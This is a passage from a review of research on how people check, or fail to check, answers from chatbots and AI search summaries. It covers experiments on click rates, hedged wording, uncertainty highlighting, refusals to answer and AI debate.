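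Using a chatbot does not always lead to worse decisions. The Nuremberg Institute for Market Decisions' *How Generative AI is Transforming Consumer Decision-making* summarizes an experiment in which Carolin Kaiser's team asked 1,503 Americans to use either ChatGPT or Google to pick the best of three smartphones or theme parks by set criteria. Participants could visit any other website, but only 12% of ChatGPT users went to an outside site, compared with 73% of Google users. Even so, 59% of ChatGPT users found the best theme park, while only 39% of Google users did.

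These results are compatible, because people who rarely check will do well or badly depending on whether the chatbot suits the task. The summary of Kaiser's study doesn't report how people did when ChatGPT was wrong, so the higher success rate in that study isn't evidence that they could spot errors.

Satisfaction is an even poorer guide. Liang, Wu and colleagues studied people using Bing Chat, which cites sources, in *How Users Interact with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2025). According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, people felt more successful with Bing Chat than with Bing's ordinary search and put in less effort, but performed no better. *From Search to Dialogue* (2026) likewise reports that 120 people had a better experience with ChatGPT than with Google and were more satisfied with their learning.

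People seldom seem to check when chat is their main tool. *Learning by Chatting?* (2026) analyzed diaries in which people described looking for information with either ChatGPT or Google. The ChatGPT group's entries, about 98 in all, included only seven instances of someone checking accuracy. In three others, people said they meant to verify something but didn't describe doing it.

Having both tools may encourage more checking. Mayerhofer and colleagues found that people verified information in a larger share of the tasks where they used both web search and chat. But one participant was so impressed by the chat's "much more reliable answers" that they trusted it on a task and got the task wrong.

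### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In a second experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues tested whether a visible warning would prompt people to check. The 120 participants compared cars with the help of GPT-3, an older model that gave the researchers a probability for each piece of text it produced. One group saw plain answers. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third saw those measurements in red and the more probable ones in green.

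The first two choices were easy, and all three groups did well. On the third, which again involved a misreported cargo space, 26% of people with plain answers chose correctly, compared with 53% of those with red highlighting alone and 58% of those with both colors.

People's query records show where the improvement came from. The table gives the share of people who asked a meaningful follow-up question, among those whose first query asked for the whole comparison at once.

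| | Followed up on the second choice, usually after a right answer | Followed up on the third choice, usually after a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 2 of 19 (11%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Highlighted answers | 5 of 24 (21%) | 15 of 31 (48%) |

People who saw plain answers were no more likely to ask again after an error, but those who saw highlighting asked again more than twice as often. The groups' average ratings of the tool's reliability did not differ significantly, so the colors seem to have made people doubt particular numbers without making them distrust the tool in general.

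To make the highlighting reliable and worth acting on, the researchers gave GPT-3 the correct measurements in advance for every query except the first one on the third choice. As a result, an error was likely to appear in red, and a second query usually corrected it. Even under these favorable conditions, more than 40% of people with highlighted answers made the wrong choice. An ordinary chatbot may rate a wrong answer as probable, or repeat its error when the user asks again.

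### Reading an explanation or reading the evidence

In an older experiment, participants got the evidence without having to look for it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge the truth of claims, such as one about the number of Neptune's moons. Other people had written the claims to be as misleading as possible. Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with one of five kinds of help.

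ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, judged 78% of the claims correctly, so the researchers could see how people did when it was right and when it was wrong. The last column counts each judgment as agreeing or disagreeing with ChatGPT's verdict, even for people who never saw it.

| What people saw | Correct when ChatGPT was right | Correct when ChatGPT was wrong | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
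| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| ChatGPT's explanation and ten Wikipedia passages | 87% | 43% | 30 points |
| Ten Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 33 points |

With only 16 people in each group, the small differences at the bottom of the table could easily be chance. The explanation and the passages differ more clearly. People who read the explanation did much worse on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, although overall accuracy was almost identical, at 74% with the explanation and 73% with the passages. Those who argued correctly against a wrong explanation most often did so because it contradicted itself.

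Adding the explanation to the passages brought no clear benefit. People given both spent about as long on each claim as people given only the passages (2.7 and 2.5 minutes), so they evidently read the evidence. But when ChatGPT was wrong, they were right 43% of the time, compared with 54% for people who had not seen its verdict. The groups were too small for this difference to be conclusive, but it suggests that a wrong answer can influence people even while they are checking it.

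The explanation alone took one minute, so people who used it made about two and a half times as many correct judgments per minute. A forager who wanted the most correct judgments for their time would choose it, even though people caught fewer errors with it. A more accurate model would strengthen this preference. If ChatGPT were right 95% of the time and people responded as they did here, they would judge 84% of claims correctly with the explanation and 78% with the passages. With the explanation, they would still accept about two thirds of ChatGPT's errors.

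### Whether searching the web helps

Advice to check a chatbot's answer usually assumes that searching the web helps people judge whether it is true. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested a similar assumption about news in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. In five studies between 2019 and 2021, people judged whether popular articles were true, most published within the previous three days. Professional fact-checkers decided which articles were true and which were false or misleading.

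The next table shows how much searching raised the share of people who rated an article as true. Studies 1 and 5 compared people told to search with people who weren't. In the other studies, the same people judged an article before and after searching.

| Study | False articles | True articles | Change in discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recent news | +5.7 points | +7.2 points | +1.5 points |
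| 2. Recent news, judged twice | +7.1 points | +2.1 points | −5.0 points |
| 3. The same news months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points | −1.9 points |
| 4. COVID-19 news | +6.7 points | +3.0 points | −3.7 points |
| 5. Recent news, with browsing records | +10.7 points | +15.0 points | +4.3 points |

In every study, searching made people more likely to believe false articles, and Yazan and colleagues cite this as a reason not to assume that web search is safer than a chatbot. But searching also tended to make people more likely to believe true articles. Their ability to tell true articles from false ones rose slightly in two studies and fell in three, and by a rough calculation only the fall in study 2 was larger than its margin of error. Overall, searching seems to have raised people's trust in the news without making them better at judging it.

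Part of the explanation is that people who searched for false articles were more likely to find unreliable news sites. In study 5, 38% of them saw at least one such site among the results, compared with 15% of those who searched for a true article. When searches about false articles used the headline or web address, 77% returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches about false articles. For one headline that warned of an "engineered famine", searches that included "engineered" led to unreliable sites 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without that word never did.

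Pasting in the wording also caused problems in Spatharioti and colleagues' first experiment. In both cases, people might have found better information by describing the problem in their own words.

However, people whose first ten results all came from highly rated sites were about as likely to believe false articles as people who hadn't searched. These sites may not have covered the stories, since most false claims are never fact-checked.

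The false articles were also hard to classify, and the fact-checkers often disagreed. When Aslett and colleagues kept only the articles with a more secure verdict, the effect remained in the same direction but was no longer statistically significant in two of four studies. News that is a day or two old is also especially hard to check. A settled fact, such as the cargo space of a 2020 car, is much easier to look up, and people with a search engine chose correctly 93% of the time.

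*COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports the opposite effect on belief. After an internet search, 104 people rated the content of misleading videos as less credible, and the average fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had doubted the videos from the start, so they may have been looking for reasons to reject them. The reported ratings cover only misleading videos, so we can't tell whether searching would also have made people doubt accurate ones.

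### Habit or cue

Yazan and colleagues' results support Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour's hypothesis that chatbot users rely on trust instead of scent. If users followed cues when deciding whether to check, they would leave a chatbot's answer more often when something about it suggested an error, which the results don't show. The support would be stronger if Yazan and colleagues had measured trust beforehand.

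Many people believe they check more selectively than they do. In their written comments, 115 of Yazan and colleagues' 199 participants described checking under certain conditions, such as when an answer sounded wrong, but only 54 opened ordinary pages for some questions and not for others. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a survey of about 1,000 people, 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time, 39 people said they never did, and 14 said they always did.

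The surveys and the browsing records may conflict less than they seem to, because checking habits can depend on the kind of task. Some participants in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) described checking as a standing practice, not a response to distrust. When asked which kinds of output they always verified, 68.0% chose factual content and 36.6% chose creative ideas. All six of Yazan and colleagues' questions were factual, so someone who always checks facts but never checks creative ideas would have checked every answer in that experiment and looked the same as someone who checks everything.

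People can also break from their habits when a cue is clear enough. In Spatharioti and colleagues' second experiment, a number shown in red prompted many people to ask again, and they could interpret the color without knowing anything about cars. The implausibly small cargo figure in the first experiment prompted nobody to ask again.

Following a valid cue also uses people's time better than checking by habit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If someone checks at random, or checks everything, one check in ten will be of a wrong answer. If people instead checked 21% of right answers and 48% of wrong ones, as they did with highlighting, they would make about 237 checks, and about 48 of those, or one in five, would be of wrong answers. They would still leave 52 wrong answers unchecked, which someone who checks everything would have a chance of catching.

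## Logs, interviews and surveys of everyday use

People in an experiment know that someone is studying how they treat an answer, which may make them more careful than usual. Browsing records come from people looking things up for their own reasons. But the records don't show which answers were wrong, so nobody can calculate discrimination from them.

### How often people open the links

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyzes the March 2025 browsing of 900 American adults who agreed to let an app track them. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) compares 409,133 ChatGPT sessions with 61.7 million Google queries, using records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025.

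| Study | Where people were | What they clicked on | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Google page with an AI summary | A link in the summary | 1% of visits |
| Pew Research Center | Google page with an AI summary | An ordinary result | 8% of visits |
| Pew Research Center | Google page without a summary | An ordinary result | 15% of visits |
| Shi and colleagues | ChatGPT | Any outside site | 5.4% of sessions |
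| Shi and colleagues | Google | Any outside site | 31.1% of queries |

The 1% is probably a little low, because Pew Research Center reran the searches in April to see what each page contained, recorded only the first three links in each summary, and looked only at the next page a person opened. For example, it would have missed a click on a link that had disappeared by April.

Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, so the drop from 15% to 8% might come from the kind of search. The same research team tested this in a later paper, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026). After adjusting for differences between queries and between people, they found that a summary was still associated with roughly half the odds of clicking on a result. The gap was smaller for longer queries. Differences between people were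 larger than the effect of the summary. Someone one standard deviation more inclined to click than average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking.

An experiment on everyday searches supports the idea that Google's AI summaries themselves reduce clicks. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, had more than 1,000 people install a browser extension that removed the summaries for some of them, chosen at random. The researchers report in ProMarket that a summary cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%. According to PPC Land, the summaries did not improve people's experience of searching.

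Shi and colleagues' comparison is less like-for-like. A ChatGPT session can contain many questions, and some sessions involve no web search and may offer no links. On Google, a click is often the only way to get an answer. Still, the difference was about 29 percentage points after the researchers adjusted for differences between households and between weeks.

People click the links in summaries so rarely that those clicks can expose only a small share of the errors. Suppose 90 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, about the rate in Oumi's audit of difficult questions. A click rate of 1% gives ten clicks. Even if all ten were on links in wrong summaries, nobody would check the other 80 wrong summaries against their sources. If people clicked without regard to accuracy, only about one of the ten clicks would be on a link in a wrong summary. The ordinary results below the summaries would get another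 80 clicks, and some of those pages might also correct an error.

### What a missing click can mean

A low click rate does not by itself show overreliance. Readers may ignore the links because the summary settled the question, because they trust Google, or because a mistake wouldn't matter. They may also reject the answer and give up without clicking. Most visits to Google results pages without an AI summary don't lead to a click either.

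In web search, "good abandonment" means leaving a results page without clicking because the page itself gave the answer. To find out how common it is, Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments*, asked trained judges at Microsoft to review recordings of whole search sessions. The judges rated 53.2% of 1,895 queries without a click as successful and 6.5% of 5,009 queries with a click as failures. The researchers deliberately included many sessions that were hard to interpret, so these are not rates for ordinary use.

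The judges inferred success from behavior, such as whether a person kept struggling with new queries, and did not assess whether the answer was true. Someone who left satisfied after reading that Bob Marley's home became a museum in 1987, rather than the correct 1986, would probably count as a success. Good abandonment therefore includes some overreliance, but the share is unknown.

Counts of link clicks also miss people who check in other ways. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, people often checked the chatbot's answers but rarely through its own links. Some readers also inspect a link without opening it. In a laboratory study, *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people hovered over ChatGPT's references about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12%.

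Shi and colleagues tracked households' use of both ChatGPT and other search engines. Among 1,008 households that began using ChatGPT regularly, searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo rose for about four weeks, but by weeks 20 to 30 they were about 39% below their earlier level. People may have made some of the early searches to check ChatGPT's answers, although a new project or a job hunt could also lead them to use both tools more. The later fall is hard to reconcile with people routinely searching Google to verify those answers.

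People also click links for reasons other than checking an answer. They clicked through in 13.6% of ChatGPT sessions amid visits to programming sites and 12.9% of those amid visits to academic sites. Programmers and researchers often need the page itself, to copy code or cite a paper. The rate was among the lowest when people were browsing reference sites, where they were more likely to be looking up facts. Shi and colleagues could not see what anyone asked, so the surrounding sites are only a rough guide to the task.

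People seem to check more when the stakes are higher. The Decoder describes a study in which people using AI Overviews scrolled more than halfway down on health or finance questions but only 34% of the way when looking for coupons. They opened a second source in 38% of sessions, far above Pew's 1%. However, a second source could be any page, not only one the summary cited, and people may check more when they know someone is observing them.

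### A learner who checked constantly

A journal can record what caught a person's attention or why they doubted an answer, which logs don't show. For *Conversations over Clicks*, one of the researchers, a doctoral student who worked in bioinformatics, kept a journal while using a chatbot to learn about AI models that analyze proteins. The student sent it 92 messages over two weeks in spring 2025. The chatbot ran on Llama 3 and could not search the web.

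The chatbot's replies looked like tutorials, but the bullet points were a poor guide to what was worth reading. In one list of software, the names gave the learner a starting point for the final report, but the descriptions beside them were largely nonsense.

Familiar context was a stronger cue, and the learner was drawn to unknown details among things they already understood. In one case, this helped correct a misunderstanding. The learner had thought "zero-shot" in a paper's title meant a way of writing prompts, and the chatbot explained that it described what the paper's model could do.

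In another case, the learner had to compare protein sequences, which normally means lining them up first. New models were known for not needing this step, so the learner asked the chatbot how these models could help. It suggested measuring the distances between the models' representations of the sequences and building a tree from those distances. This fitted what the learner knew and looked promising, but the learner could not verify the specifics elsewhere. The paper treats the result as nonsense, although failing to find a source doesn't prove that an idea is wrong.

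The learner knew about hallucinations and checked so often that the paper describes "verification fatigue". The chatbot's replies averaged 208 words and the learner's messages 32, so each short question produced a lot of text to verify. The learner still missed one error. The chatbot said that its training data ran to December 2022 and added "rest assured", when the correct date was December 2023. The learner repeated the wrong date in the journal and noticed the mistake only when analyzing the chats later, even though some replies had contained information from 2023.

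One person's experience with an older model shows that someone can check a great deal and still miss an error that the chatbot's other replies contradict, but it can't show how often this happens.

### Blind users' forums and chatbots

The 14 blind people interviewed for *Finding the Signal in the Noise* all used AI daily. Only five used accessibility forums that often, although participants valued advice from people who had faced the same problem.

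On a forum, other people's replies help a reader judge an answer, a cue that a single AI answer lacks. One participant was looking for a fix for a script error in JAWS, a screen reader. The first reply looked right, but the next person wrote that it worked only on older versions, and another gave different instructions for Windows 11. A chatbot could have given the outdated fix without these corrections. But participants said that listening to a forum thread of 20 posts could take 25 to 30 minutes.

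AI answers were quicker to get but could be slow to check. A sighted person can often see at once that a button named in the instructions doesn't exist, while a screen reader user may have to go through the whole menu to find out. One participant repeated a set of faulty steps two or three times, suspecting they had made a mistake, before deciding that the AI was wrong. In terms of the threshold rule, checking takes these users more effort, and a failed attempt is weaker evidence of an AI error because the user might have made a mistake.

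Participants checked invented references instead of accepting them immediately, which most experiments on citations would not lead one to expect. False cues in the form of plausible titles, version numbers and web addresses prompted them to waste time opening the links and comparing other sources before they concluded that the reference was inaccurate or fictitious.

Ten participants preferred structured, step-by-step answers, and one gave the practical reason that a screen reader can jump between the items in a list.

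Interviews are a good source on how much time and effort checking takes and which mistakes people catch. They can't show what share of wrong answers people miss, because participants can't report errors they never noticed.

### What people say about checking

Surveys reach far more people but depend on what they remember and will admit. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a nationally representative British survey by Ipsos in which one in four ChatGPT users said they click on links. The survey was part of a study for a publishers' association, whose members lose visitors when people don't click.

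The logged figure is almost the same. In Shi and colleagues' records, 25.6% of households that used ChatGPT clicked through at least once in ten months. The two studies differ in country, year and method, so the close match is partly luck. But the logs show how a quarter of users can truthfully say they click on links even though only about one session in 19 includes a click.

The remaining households may have no clicks because few of their sessions were recorded, rather than because they never click. Households averaged only about seven recorded ChatGPT sessions each. If every session had the same 5.4% chance of a click, about two thirds of households with seven sessions would have no clicks. The actual share without a click was 74.4%, not much higher.

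A much larger share of people, about 95% in *When Should I Trust This?*, say that they verify answers at least some of the time. That could include people who check only one answer in 20, or who use a search engine instead of the chatbot's links, so the logs don't prove that anyone was exaggerating. The logs do make it unlikely that many ChatGPT users regularly check answers by opening the links provided. Researchers could make a fairer comparison by recording people's browsing and asking those same people how often they check answers and how they do it.

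### Benefits as currency, knowledge as a cost

Klein-Avraham, Jonas and colleagues (2026) used foraging theory to design the survey in *Information Foraging With Generative AI*. They analyzed answers from 562 people in Germany and 500 in Israel, collected in August and September 2024. They treated the perceived benefits of AI as the forager's currency, meaning what a person tries to gain. To measure these benefits, they asked whether AI gives understandable information and responds to users' needs.

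The researchers used people's knowledge of AI's limits as a measure of the cost of using it. To test that knowledge, they asked respondents to judge three false statements, one of which was that AI answers are always true. They then sorted the 413 people who used AI at least several times a month into groups with similar answers.

| Group | People | Rating of AI information as comprehensible (1–5) | Limits recognized, out of 3 | Used AI for science information |
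|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany: Naïve Enthusiasts | 24 | 4.4 | 0.3 | 100% |
| Germany: GenAI-Savvy Abstainers | 94 | 4.1 | 2.3 | 63% |
| Germany: Cautious Skeptics | 21 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 52% |
| Germany: Passive Optimists | 20 | 3.6 | 1.3 | 40% |
| Israel: Favoring Pragmatists | 132 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 76% |
| Israel: Reserved Experts | 56 | 3.5 | 2.3 | 73% |
| Israel: Skeptical Minimalists | 66 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 62% |

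Klein-Avraham and colleagues conclude that in both Germany and Israel, people who saw large benefits in AI and knew little about its limits were most inclined to use it for science, where mistakes can be serious. The evidence comes mainly from 24 Germans. In Israel, the best-informed group used AI for science almost as often as the most enthusiastic group, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant. Two of the German groups also knew little about AI's limits but used it for science less often than the well-informed group.

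The 24 enthusiasts also used the most tools, 3.4 on average compared with 1.5 or fewer in the other German groups. The survey listed the tools each person used regularly and counted respondents as using AI for science if they ticked at least one. People who used more tools had more chances to tick one, which may explain part of the 100% figure.

Knowledge is also an odd measure of cost. A person who believes that AI answers are always true expects a lower risk of being misled, but the actual risk is no lower, and they may suffer more because of that belief. The score is better understood as a rough sign of how likely a person thinks an error is, which is one of the quantities in the threshold rule. The currency isn't purely a measure of benefit either. The supplement to *Information Foraging with Generative AI* shows that both questions came from a set about trust, so the survey may measure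 trust more than the gains people get from AI.

### Scent without a measurement

Unlike Fu and Pirolli, none of these studies of everyday use calculates scent as a number. The learner in *Conversations over Clicks* identified scent in replies they had already read. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* describes AI tools as having a "stronger scent" because they seem to require less effort, which is closer to what Srinivasa Ragavan and Alipour call trust. The same paper uses the term closer to its original meaning when discussing forum links labelled only "here" or "more", which gave participants no idea where they led. Klein-Avraham and colleagues mention scent but measured neither scent nor checking.

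The data for a real test may already exist. Chapekis and colleagues saved the text of the AI summaries and up to three of the sources cited in each. Their panelists made roughly 16,000 visits to pages with summaries, so a click rate of 1% gives about 160 clicks, more than the 91 link choices in the first test of SNIF-ACT. Researchers could calculate the scent of each link and check whether people chose the link with the strongest scent.

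The researchers could also check the summaries for errors and see whether people clicked more often when a summary was wrong, but that would be harder to establish. If 9% of the summaries were wrong and people clicked without regard to accuracy, only about 14 of the 160 clicks would follow a wrong summary, which is too few to detect anything but a large difference. Some summaries may also have changed between the search in March and the day in April when the researchers saved them.

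## Experiments with cues designed to expose errors

Readers seldom open the links in everyday chatbot answers, and a chatbot can put most other cues on a wrong answer as easily as on a right one. Some researchers have therefore built cues meant to help readers notice errors. Under the threshold rule, a check is worth making when p × d × L is greater than c, so a cue can help by showing where an error is more likely (p), making a check more likely to catch it (d), or making the check quicker (c).

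### Answers that admit doubt

The simplest such cue is wording that expresses uncertainty. For *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Everyone could search the web. Three groups also saw answers taken from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, four right and four wrong, while a fourth group had no AI. One of the three groups saw the answers unchanged. For the other two, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but...").

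| What people saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Said they used their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 80.9% | 63.9% | 19.1% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% | 27.0% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% | 23.2% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 92.9% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, while the smaller effects of impersonal hedges could be due to chance. Because half the AI's answers were right, each point of accuracy corresponds to two points of discrimination, so first-person hedges raised discrimination by about 18 points. People trusted the AI less, and they also got better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

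The hedges appeared at random, so people couldn't have used them to tell which answers were wrong. The next table compares hedged and unhedged answers and comes from a separate exploratory analysis.

| Answers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 21.5 points |
| First-person group, unhedged | 92.2% | 56.4% | 35.8 points |
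| First-person group, hedged | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41.2 points |
| Impersonal group, unhedged | 94.8% | 67.2% | 27.6 points |
| Impersonal group, hedged | 83.1% | 52.0% | 31.1 points |

Most of the first-person group's advantage appeared on the unhedged answers. Seeing some hedges may have made people more careful with every answer, although the groups may also have differed by chance. People in that group said they ran their own search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The hedge raised their estimate of p, and the extra checking may explain the rest of their advantage. The hedge also made them less willing to use the system again (2.91 out of five, compared with 3.25 for plain answers).

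*When Should I Trust This?* reports a June 2025 experiment that gave participants no chance to check the answer they saw. Each of 5,151 American adults looked at a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The wrong version of the drug answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Many of the answers included a sign of high or low confidence, assigned regardless of accuracy. The sign was a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or wording such as "not all the sources I checked agree".

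People rated the accuracy of answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of five, on average, and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77, and wrong ones 3.62. The arbitrary label therefore affected belief as much as whether the answer was right, and its effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. When people can't follow up their doubts, a random sign of uncertainty seems only to lower trust.

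Readers also disagree about what a confidence score means. In interviews for the same paper, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as the share that came from the cited source. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found a noticeable gap between the position an AI took on a claim and the position people thought it had taken, so wording alone may not convey the AI's position.

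*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports a better result. Once people could see an AI's confidence levels, they followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. They had already worked with the AI without seeing these levels, so practice may explain part of the gain.

### Declining to answer

A chatbot can also refuse to answer when it is unsure. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 questions with responses from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The AI declined none, two or four questions, depending on the group. Half of the answers it gave were right, and half contained errors that the researchers had asked the models to write.

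People were most satisfied with right answers, less satisfied with wrong ones and least satisfied with refusals, even though they rated the wrong answers as less accurate than the right ones. A refusal without a reason scored about 1.2 out of five. Adding a reason, such as conflicting information, raised the score to 1.91 when refusals were rare, but only to 1.41 when they were more frequent. Training a model on such ratings would reward it for guessing, much as Kalai and colleagues describe.

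When an AI refuses to answer a question, people can't accept a wrong answer from it. But in this experiment, refusals didn't help people judge the answers it did give. The gap between people's accuracy ratings for right and wrong answers was about the same however often the AI refused.

### How doubtful words get their color

Other designs mark the part of an answer most likely to be wrong. This requires a confidence score, and *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes several ways to get one. Using the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words takes little computation, but commercial providers usually don't release them. Methods that call the model several times take more computation. A third approach converts hedging phrases in the answer, such as "probably", into a number.

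*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* uses the first method for single words. A model often builds a word from several pieces, so the formula averages the logarithms of their probabilities:

uncertainty = 1 − exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + ... + log pₙ) / n]

If a word's three pieces have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, its uncertainty is 40%. The display gives more uncertain words a darker red background.

The score measures how probable the model's wording was, not how likely the claim is to be true. A model may give "doctor" and "physician" each a low probability, although either would be correct. Comparing several answers avoids some of this problem but can miss the errors that readers most need help finding. *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that the resulting uncertainty scores are lowest when a model repeats the same false claim every time.

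### Whether marks help when the scores are poor

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* compared ways of showing such scores by giving 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Some people saw the doubtful words in red. Others saw either one score for the whole answer or a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. These scores came from asking the model how sure it was. The researchers did not adjust them, even when they showed high confidence in a wrong answer.

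| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| A score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Doubtful words in red | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays improved discrimination, and the apparent drop with a single score could be due to chance. Marking words in red significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, although a warning should reduce it.

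People who saw the step scores searched the web for 24.7% of questions, compared with 34.2% for people without scores, and clicked fewer links. But they targeted their searches better, searching 15.7% of the time when the AI was right and 33.9% when it was wrong. The group without scores showed no significant difference between the two cases. Better targeting didn't lead to more correct answers, perhaps because the questions were hard to settle even with a search. In terms of the threshold rule, the scores gave people a better idea of p, but d was too low for this to help much.

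*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested red highlighting in GPT-4o's answers to logic questions from the American law school entrance exam. The highlighting was strong for words to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37%, and light for those between that and 61%. A second group saw a reminder under every answer to verify it. A third saw an argument that never named the option it supported, so people had to work out which one it was. The table covers cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's.

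| What people saw | Switched to right advice | Switched to wrong advice | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Argument without the answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Highlighting mostly lowered trust in all the advice. People who saw it also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and spent longer on it. Surprisingly, the plain reminder did best, even though it was the same under every answer. It may have prompted people to reread the argument, but its 17-point gain could also be due to chance, since the margin of error is roughly 20 points. The reminder brought no clear benefit when the same people guessed how many beans were in a jar.

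*AI Knows Best?* (2025) likewise found that highlighting within the text had no notable effect on overreliance in decisions about tutoring. Spatharioti and colleagues' colored numbers worked better, but the colors indicated errors unusually reliably.

### Making a claim quicker to check

A display can show the evidence for a claim instead of estimating whether the claim is true. *When Should I Trust This?* showed interviewees one design in which clicking a citation opened a panel with an excerpt from the cited page, so readers could check the claim more easily, without leaving the chat to hunt for the passage. The interviewees valued sources but still worried about the effort of checking them and whether they were reliable.

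*HoT* (2025) tested a related display, in which a language model highlights facts in a question and the places in its reasoning that use them. People took about 47 seconds to judge an answer with these highlights, nearly 25% less time than without them. But when the answer was wrong, the highlights tended to make people believe it, which the paper compares to the effect of misleading citations.

A quicker check is therefore not always better. Suppose acting on a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes and a check catches half of all errors. Cutting the check from 63 seconds to 47 lowers the error rate above which checking saves time from about 10% to about 8%. If the highlights also reduce the share of errors caught from 50% to 37.5%, that threshold returns to about 10% and the gain disappears. The doctors who used CORA faced a similar risk when a highlighted passage seemed to support a wrong answer.

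A program could also flag claims that the cited page doesn't support. In Oumi's audit of AI Overviews, about 12% of unsupported claims came from overviews with a wrong answer, compared with 6% of supported claims. If a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes and a check catches half of all errors, the flag should affect whether a reader checks a claim only when a check takes between 36 and 72 seconds. If checks are quicker, the reader should check every claim, and if they are slower, none. The flag would be more useful if it marked claims that the page contradicts, because the reader would then have specific evidence of an error.

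In their 2025 paper on sources and explanations, Kim and colleagues propose software that finds and highlights contradictions within an answer. In their own materials, a quarter of the explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and people still accepted about 70% of those answers. If software caught every contradiction and people rejected every answer it flagged, acceptance of wrong answers with explanations would fall substantially, from about 80% to 62%, but people would still accept most of them. Acceptance of right answers would not change, because none of their explanations contained a contradiction.

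### A second answer or an opponent

Answers can also contradict each other, as with the three birthdays that Kalai and colleagues got from one model. Showing answers side by side lets a reader see the conflict and gives them a reason to check. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that such conflicts can reduce overreliance. The cue fails when both answers contain the same mistake, which is more likely if they come from the same model.

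Showing people whether the parts of an AI's advice agree can do little to help them tell right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* split an AI's advice into separate parts for different kinds of data, so that people could see whether the parts agreed. Across four versions of the display, for every extra percentage point of right advice that people followed, they rejected 0.88 points less of the wrong advice. The ratio would be 1 if people had become equally more likely to follow right and wrong advice, so their ability to distinguish the two hardly changed.

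A stronger design gives the reader two AIs told to argue opposite sides. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, one copy of GPT-4o argued for the claim and another argued against it over three rounds, and the participant could question them. In others, a single copy argued for a side chosen at random.

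| Format | Correct before | Correct after | Discrimination after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two opposing AIs | 63.2% | 70.1% | About 40 points |
| One AI | 61.4% | 60.0% | About 20 points |

The last column uses the same conversion from accuracy as before. When the single AI argued against a correct belief, people gave up that belief about half the time. In a debate, an opponent offers some protection because pointing out the flaw in a misleading argument helps its own case, and this raises d. Among people with mainstream views on COVID-19, a right answer turned into a wrong one in 8.6% of sessions with debate and 22.9% of sessions with one AI. Among skeptics, debate's advantage was smaller and could be due to chance.

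The drawback of debate is that each session took about 11 minutes, which is too long for checking something like a museum's opening date. The comparison is also biased in favor of debate, because the single AI was instructed to defend a falsehood half the time, and ordinary chatbots are not.

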